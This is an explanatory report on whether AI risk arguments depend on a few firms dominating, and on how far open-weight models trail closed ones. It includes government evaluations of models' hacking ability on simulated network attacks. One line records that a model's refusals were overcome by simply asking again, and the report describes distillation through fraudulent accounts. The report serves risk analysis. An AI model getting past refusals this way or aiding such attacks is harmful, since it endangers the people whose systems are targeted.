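# Do the risks of AI depend on a few firms staying dominant?

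## What does it mean to say that AI is concentrated or widely available?

The artificial intelligence (AI) now in general use comes from large models. These are computer programs that developers train by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the program predicts text or other data well. Only a small number of organisations can train the most capable models. Many arguments that AI could do catastrophic harm assume a particular structure for this industry, such as one firm far ahead of the rest, a handful of close rivals, or a world in which anybody can get a powerful model. If the assumption is wrong, some of these arguments fail, but others still hold.

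This report considers three kinds of harm. In a seizure of power, a few people use AI to gain the ability to make decisions that bind everyone else, with little left to check them. In a loss of control, people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, or the institutions that run on them. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats such mechanisms separately because they may have different causes and safeguards. Misuse, for instance, can begin with a system that works as its makers intended.

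### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold most of what the model has learned, and anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer, meaning any company, state or research group that trains models, can keep that file private or give it away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of choices. Some developers let nobody outside use the model. Others offer access through an app, or through an interface that lets people's own software send the model requests. Some also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. All these models are closed, because outsiders never possess the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models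 "open source", but that term properly requires more, including the training data and code, which most developers who publish weights keep private.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The term is relative, so a model falls behind the frontier when others pass it. The leading American developers keep the weights of their strongest models private. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

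Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without telling the developer, fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with other models, strip out its safeguards and pass the result on. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that such changes take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and cannot recall it. Websites can delete their copies, but others will survive. Mistral AI once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party could control it. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release, an asymmetry that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call a defining feature of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

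For that reason, much of the policy debate is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If nine equally capable models are already on the internet, a tenth adds little marginal risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

Even when anyone can download a model, many people lack the hardware to run it well. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes (Simon Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and the cloud company Lambda used 16 graphics processors in one cluster to serve a single copy. People do run large models on small machines, but they can be very slow. In March, Willison (2026) recorded that one enthusiast had the earlier Kimi K2.5 running on an Apple computer at about 1.7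 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which is too slow for most work. Because the largest models need so much compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI), Tse and colleagues expect the danger of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

Training the model's successor is harder still. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the weights do not include the data or methods used to train them. The chipmaker NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. A holder with enough money can still build on a model it has downloaded or rented. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 a good deal further, but it started from a model that Moonshot had already paid to make. Distillation, the training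 of one model on the outputs of another, also requires somebody to have built the stronger model first. No one can take downloaded weights away from their holder, but the model slowly goes out of date.

### Concentrated in what sense?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested describing the arrival of very powerful AI by how concentrated it is, ranging from a rapid advance inside one organisation in one country to an advance involving many organisations and countries. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, agreed that this matters but objected that people use the word for three different things. Development is concentrated when few organisations produce most of the cutting-edge models. Provision is concentrated when few companies run the models and offer access to them, whether or not they trained them. Control is concentrated when few people decide which tasks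 AI systems perform, and it can range from a single government commanding every major system to billions of users each directing their own. Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and that provision was probably consolidating, while control remained spread among many users.

The three can differ widely for a single model. Kimi K3 has one developer but many providers, and its users decide what to ask of it. Its developer, Moonshot, had so little compute to spare that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the unveiling, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A week later Moonshot published the weights, and Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to competing hosts. By late November OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* page listed 19 providers, and the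 busiest single listing handled about 14% of the model's traffic there.

This dispersal has limits. Moonshot's licence requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Publishing weights also doesn't guarantee that people will use many different models. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and a far more crowded field of open ones, but found that users of open models had concentrated on a few of them.

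One reader of Barnett's essay doubted that the three senses could vary independently. The reader argued that whoever develops or hosts an AI system can cut everyone else off at a critical moment, so control follows from the other two. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which would have the final say over its rented servers in a conflict but gives its customers wide discretion because it depends on their fees. In future, contracts and law might bind AI hosts more tightly. Barnett granted that people could be mistaken about who was in control, for instance if a government had been able to nationalise AI all along.

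The reply works for ordinary commerce, but it works less well when the prize is so large that lost revenue no longer deters anyone, such as in a bid to take over a country. For judging risk, who prevails when the developer, host and user disagree matters more than who normally writes the instructions. Publishing a model's weights strengthens the user's position against the developer, who cannot revoke them, but helps less against the owner of the chips the model runs on.

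Barnett's scheme leaves out the chip layer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites research showing that talk of open models obscures how concentrated the compute and infrastructure behind them are. It also draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market has both the money and the motive to buy political influence, so market power and political power reinforce each other.

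### Market share, a lead, and a decisive advantage

Market share measures sales or use, and a lead is one developer's advantage in capability over the next. A firm can have a large market share without a lead, and a lead doesn't necessarily let it impose its will on others. In July 2026, Moonshot was near the front in capability while it was turning customers away. Benchmark results generally put its K3 model above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

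A decisive strategic advantage is a far stronger condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the world completely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that the condition depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because a dominant power has to withstand present and future attacks from everyone else. So an AI system, or a group of people with one, could cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage.

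A large lead in AI may not be enough for a firm to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought others were more likely to seize such a firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking theirs without serious consequences. He made an exception for a fast and unexpected change in the importance of different resources. If the capacity to do AI research abruptly became most of what counts, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%.

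The same group argued about whether the atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive lead in 1945, when no other country had one. People still disagree about this. One participant thought that the country could have dominated the world if it had been willing to use the bomb without restraint. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would hardly have given in after losing a few more cities. Grace pointed out that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found that hard.

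### Four possible assumptions and three tests

An argument about AI risk may depend on one particular firm staying ahead, or only on some developer, whichever it is, being ahead at a critical moment. It may instead depend on there being few enough developers that they can act together or shut others out, whether or not any of them has a lead. Some arguments may not depend on any of these conditions.

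Three changes to the imagined world help to tell which:

- Replace the leader. Put a different developer in first place, perhaps in a different country, and leave everything else alone.
- Shrink the lead. Let the runner-up trail by days instead of months or years.
- Multiply the developers. Suppose that fifty organisations train frontier models instead of five.

After each change, ask whether the conclusion still follows.

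| What the argument assumes | Replace the leader | Shrink the lead | Multiply the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular firm stays ahead | Fails | Fails | Survives if that firm is still ahead |
| Some developer is ahead at a critical moment | Survives | Fails | Survives if someone is still ahead |
| There are few developers in total | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| None of these | Survives | Survives | Survives |

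Real arguments are less clear-cut than the table, because a change often makes the conclusion less likely without ruling it out. It helps to make one change at a time. Barnett's distinction also matters here, because publishing a model's weights increases the number of providers and users without adding a frontier developer. The tests show only what an argument depends on, so an argument that holds up under every change may still be false.

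If a company's model is so much better than the alternatives that hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on it, the company can cut any of them off and can therefore dictate terms to a government.

The argument assumes that some developer is far enough ahead that its customers cannot make do with the next best model. It does not depend on which firm that is. If the lead shrinks, the threat loses most of its force, because a ministry that loses access can switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good. If forty-five more developers enter the market but the leader stays well ahead, the argument still largely holds, because the ministry has more alternatives but all of them are much worse.

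It also assumes that the ministry can get the leading model only from the company that built it. If that company had published its weights, the ministry could take the same model to another host, as the customers whom Moonshot turned away in July 2026 could do a week later. A small lead protects the ministry only while the rivals act independently. If the five best developers agreed to cut it off together, or one government ordered all five to do so, the ministry's access would depend on the number of developers and hardly at all on the size of anyone's lead.

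## How far do downloadable models trail the leaders, and what sets the gap?

If every AI company refused to serve a ministry, the ministry would have to rely on downloadable models. How much worse off it would be depends on the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. This gap also determines how long defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability reaches everybody. Researchers usually express it as a lag, the time between when any model first reaches a level of capability and when an open-weight model does.

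### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. The first closed model at that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days earlier, on 1 September.

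By 3 December, when Raschka wrote, nobody had published better weights, so the best open model was 93 days behind. The lag grows daily until a stronger open model appears and then drops, so averaging over all days gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days. On release day, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

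A lag in days doesn't measure how much better the newest closed model is. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai. On another Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored 60.

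The subtraction is also backward-looking. It measures the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched, not how long open models will take to match today's best. Ihle and colleagues (2026) chose this version in *How far behind are open models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, because it is the only one anyone can calculate before an open model reaches 368.

### The main measurements

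From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. To measure the gap in months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. In October 2025, it had estimated an average gap of three months and about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

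The measured lag depends heavily on the meaning of "not significantly better". Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, so on the stricter test it was already at least five months behind at release. But the margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159, wide enough to overlap with much newer models.

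Several closed developers were close together at the front in Epoch's data for spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, each with a margin of error of several points. These scores give little support to arguments that need one company to be clearly ahead of all others, at least for released models.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reached a similar estimate of 4.4 months from different data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). It used measurements by METR, a non-profit that rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

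Ihle and colleagues found a much longer lag on some tests. They set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after a closed model first crossed a threshold an open one did, collecting about 110 such intervals. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, which matches Raschka's figure for R1. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

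#### Hacking

Governments have paid most attention to the lag in cyber capabilities, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. The institute gave each model up to five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen of the tasks needed only some technical background, and eight would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

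The institute also tested both models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten tries. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when new.

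From these results, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

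AISI warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would soon match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had seen. Kimi K3 did not match the leaders in July. In a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries. It was also tested on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing, which K3 never achieved and the leading models achieved on an average of 20 flaws.

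By September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that it could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the comparison. Their finding that both models have this ability also doesn't show that the two perform equally well. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber benchmarks. The firm Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that downloadable models generally lag by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling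 every six months safety researchers find* (2026).

### Why the estimates disagree

The comparison is easiest for GLM-5.2, because several groups tested it within weeks of its release. One of them, the American centre CAISI (2026), assessed its general ability and its hacking ability separately.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work (Mozilla's chart) | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 2 months |
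| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The model is the same in every row, so the spread of two to seven months must come from the tests. The long attack requires planning over many steps, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it treats the networks as weaker evidence.

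A model's familiarity with a test also affects the measured gap. The questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can adjust a model until its scores improve. Epoch warns that developers of open models seem to do more of this. Ihle and colleagues explain the difference of about four months between their public and private results the same way. In September 2026 Epoch published a test that asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch's findings, reports that open models trailed by about seven months on it.

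The private results could exaggerate the lag, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Some closed developers have had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Closed developers also tend to have more models in the tests, so one of them is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck. Ihle and colleagues mention all three problems, but they speculate that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from.

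Estimates of past gaps can also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so on Raschka's index an open model caught up with GPT-4o in about ten weeks. *Are open models catching up*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, scores each generation of models on tests from its own period. On that measure, Llama 3.1 405B had only just caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models took seven months to match GPT-4o, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

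The measurements also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose by a month. Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had widened since. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year, but the widening gap found by Ihle's group is a good reason not to take the rates literally.

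All these figures count from the day a developer released or announced a closed model, but developers have their models before then. If a company had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, the true lag behind the best model would be three months longer than published. A model the company never released would not appear in the data at all. Raschka and Epoch both warn of this. So if the test scores are right, each figure is a lower bound on how far the public trails the leading developer's own staff. Withheld models matter most to arguments about seizing power.

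The published lags are the right ones to use for estimating when the public will get an ability that paying customers have today. Nearly all of them fall between two and ten months. I would put more weight on the upper half of that range for work unlike any public benchmark, and on four to seven months for hacking.

### Having a model and being able to run it

The figures above compare models as companies host them, at full size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* (2026). The parameters are divided into 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 at a time. This reduces computation, but the hardware must hold all 896 in memory because any may be needed next. The makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, and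 Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more.

Smaller open models need less hardware but are less capable. Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla's report, says the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. In June, GLM-5.2 had trailed the best closed model by 9 points on a version of the same index.

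Small models also catch up, but they take longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer gaming graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Someone who wants to work privately on a home computer therefore faces a lag of up to a year, while someone willing to rent a large machine or use a hosting company faces a lag of only a few months. The lag hardly matters for some purposes. One reader of the study by Ihle and colleagues had paid access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose a small open model for programming, because it was good enough and left the reader in charge of the code.

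### How capabilities spread

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability can become widely available while the leaders stay ahead. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"). The same savings also let the richest developers reach levels nobody had reached before (the "performance effect").

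Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on training each year, a second spends $100 million and a third $10 million. In year 0, a million dollars buys one unit of useful training. Efficiency then triples every year for all three.

| Year | $1 billion a year | $100 million a year | $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 900 | 90 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 2,700 | 270 |
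| 4 | 81,000 | 8,100 | 810 |
| 5 | 243,000 | 24,300 | 2,430 |

If it takes 1,000 units to build a model that can design a dangerous virus, only the richest developer can build that model in year 0. The second can build one soon after year 2, and the third soon after year 4. But the richest has ten times as many units as the second in every row, so if anything dangerous or decisive happens at 20,000 units, the richest reaches that level first.

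The lag in years is the logarithm of the spending ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In this example, that is log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If all three developers also tripled their spending every year, useful training would grow ninefold a year and the lag would fall to just over one year, although the spending ratio would still be tenfold. So the lag can shrink because everyone is progressing faster, without anyone catching up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, made this point about the newest open models. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now".

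Real followers have done much better than the example predicts. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations against 5.8 × 10²⁴). K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. It also scored slightly above xAI's Grok 4, which was released less than seven months before it and used an estimated 86 times as much training computation. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. On those figures, if better efficiency were the only reason K2.5 came so close to GPT-5, efficiency would have to rise about 170-fold a year. Moonshot says that its design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier.

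#### Copying ideas

Some of the difference must come from what followers learn from leaders. A leader pays for the experiments that fail, and other developers can see from its success which direction is worth trying. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1-preview, but the release showed that a model could do much better if its developer trained it to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek had a comparable model 130 days later and published the weights and an account of the training, which other developers could then build on.

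Firms behind the leaders also develop ideas of their own. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* (2026), Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, built its own efficient training software because it was short of chips. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest reason Z.ai's fairly small model keeps pace with the best public American ones is that its team is experienced, having worked on the same line of models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

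#### Distillation

A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids the expensive process of finding good solutions by trial and error.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. This distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error for more than 10,000 steps, which took more compute, the model solved 47%.

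American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, a form of distillation, and say that Chinese companies do it anyway. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

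Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results, The Decoder reported. Mowshowitz believed that Moonshot had distilled Claude, probably the Fable model above all, but that this fell far short of a full explanation, and he pointed to how large K3 is. The dates also suggest that Fable's role was limited. Claude Fable 5 was released publicly on 9 June 2026, according to Raschka, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last five weeks of work unless Moonshot had earlier access.

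Followers can distil a model only if they can query it, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself also prevents them from distilling it. The lag would then probably grow, and public tests would not show it.

### What keeps followers behind

Days before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Its founder, Dylan Patel, later said Moonshot's small and very talented team had made up for much of the shortage of computing power. He also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips in other countries, which weakens the American export controls meant to keep chips from them.

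The shortage is still large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019, as the share held by governments and universities fell. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI compute and is more than a year and a half old, but it shows that computing power is far more concentrated than the ability to develop a good model.

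Training a strong model takes a lot of compute for a limited time, but serving it to millions of people, or running many copies as researchers or programmers, takes compute every day. Moonshot could build K3 but could not serve everyone who wanted it. Two developers with equally good models can therefore get very different amounts of work out of them, and gaps in benchmark scores don't measure that difference.

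Revenue adds to the gap because it pays for the next round of training. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open. Yet the Linux Foundation found that closed models had earned 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to train their models continuously on user feedback, little of which reaches developers whose models run on other people's machines.

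The lag also depends on whether developers near the frontier are willing to publish their weights. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, attributes China's openness partly to its lack of chips, because a company that cannot serve many customers loses less business by giving its model away. By that reasoning, Moonshot might keep its weights private if it had plenty of compute. Other companies have already become more selective. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 but offers Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba published many of its earlier Qwen models but also offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. If the Chinese developers all stopped publishing, the best new open weights would come from American companies such as Amazon, and the lag would be about six months instead of three, based on Raschka's figures for December 2026.

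## How have forecasts of who would lead in AI held up?

In mid-2024, Meta published the best free models, so anyone worried that companies might stop releasing strong ones would have been watching Meta. By 2026 they would have been watching Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, two of which did not exist in 2022. People who write about the risks of AI often have to guess which companies will lead, and enough time has passed to check some of their guesses.

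A forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to consider separately which firm leads, how many firms are near the front, how long the lead is, and whether the best models are open.

### Who led between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI clearly led in 2023, when it released GPT-4. SemiAnalysis divides the years since 2022 into three eras and credits OpenAI with starting the second one too, when it released o1-preview in September 2024. OpenAI and Google then took turns at the top of the benchmarks. Anthropic seldom competed for that place. It was turning its Claude models into programming agents, which carry out a task over many steps, and the third era has centered on agents. In April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model that scored above Meta's newest on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.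 By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison.

Models also hold first place for less time. SemiAnalysis counted an average of 213 days between frontier releases in the first era and 120 in the second. In the third, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days. SemiAnalysis calls these two companies a duopoly. That description fits what programmers pay for better than it fits the benchmark rankings, where Google was still near the top in spring.

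The lead in revenue took longer to change. AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's had passed $2 billion by February 2024. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it put its own figure at about $1 billion at the start of that year and over $5 billion by August. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post from June 2026, gives more than $25 billion for OpenAI that spring and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic above $65 billion in August 2026, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November.

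The last two figures do not show that Anthropic is now the larger business, because the two companies count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would record $80. Axios reported in October that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI, which had circulated in September, came from counting partners' sales Anthropic's way. On that basis, the two companies had similar revenue in late summer, with OpenAI perhaps slightly ahead. Outsiders cannot include Google in the comparison, because its parent company, Alphabet, reports sales of AI models as part of much larger businesses such as cloud computing.

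Anthropic's sales grew from about $1 billion to roughly the same level as OpenAI's in about twenty months. A forecaster who ranked the two companies by sales at the beginning of 2025 would have had little reason to expect this.

### The fear of Google

OpenAI grew out of a forecast about who would lead in AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this message among correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies. Both sides had reasons to publish some messages and not others, but the fear of Google recurs for years in messages from several people.

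Musk was particularly worried about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. DeepMind did not create one in that time, but one failure can't refute a forecast that allows for any chance between 10% and 50%.

He and his colleagues had good grounds for thinking Google was far ahead. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers at a leading research conference. Google had 83, and the most productive universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's founders that they were on "a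 path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought only a merger with Tesla offered any hope, and he called even that hope small in an email that OpenAI (2024) published. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources.

Five years later OpenAI was ahead and Google was trying to catch up. Musk had named the wrong firm, but he had allowed for a different outcome if OpenAI raised the billions of dollars a year that he rightly said the work needed, and it did. OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and far more later. Karpathy was also right that OpenAI needed far more capital to compete, but he had considered and dismissed this way of getting it. He thought that attaching OpenAI to a large company other than Tesla would fail because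 the cultures would not fit, and he saw no other way for OpenAI to reach Google's scale of capital within ten years.

Two writers from the same period listed the companies they expected to matter most. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, named seven giants in *AI Superpowers* (2018): Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The futurist Amy Webb named the same seven, plus IBM and Apple, in *The Big Nine* (2019). Neither list included OpenAI, which had existed for three years. They could not have included Anthropic, founded in 2021, or DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023.

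Of the nine, only Google has been consistently near the front with closed models of its own. Facebook, now called Meta, and Alibaba have both at times been among the leaders in open models. The lists are a better guide to who supplies the money and computing. Microsoft was offering OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million as early as 2016, and Amazon became one of Anthropic's main investors. Lee was also partly right about countries. He expected China to match or pass the United States, at a time when many Americans regarded Chinese companies as copyists. China hasn't passed it, but its developers are months behind instead of years. He reasoned that most of the great discoveries had been made and that success now depended on applying them, which would favour China because of its data and hard-working entrepreneurs. But the language models that followed came from a new wave of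 discovery, much of it American.

#### What would leak

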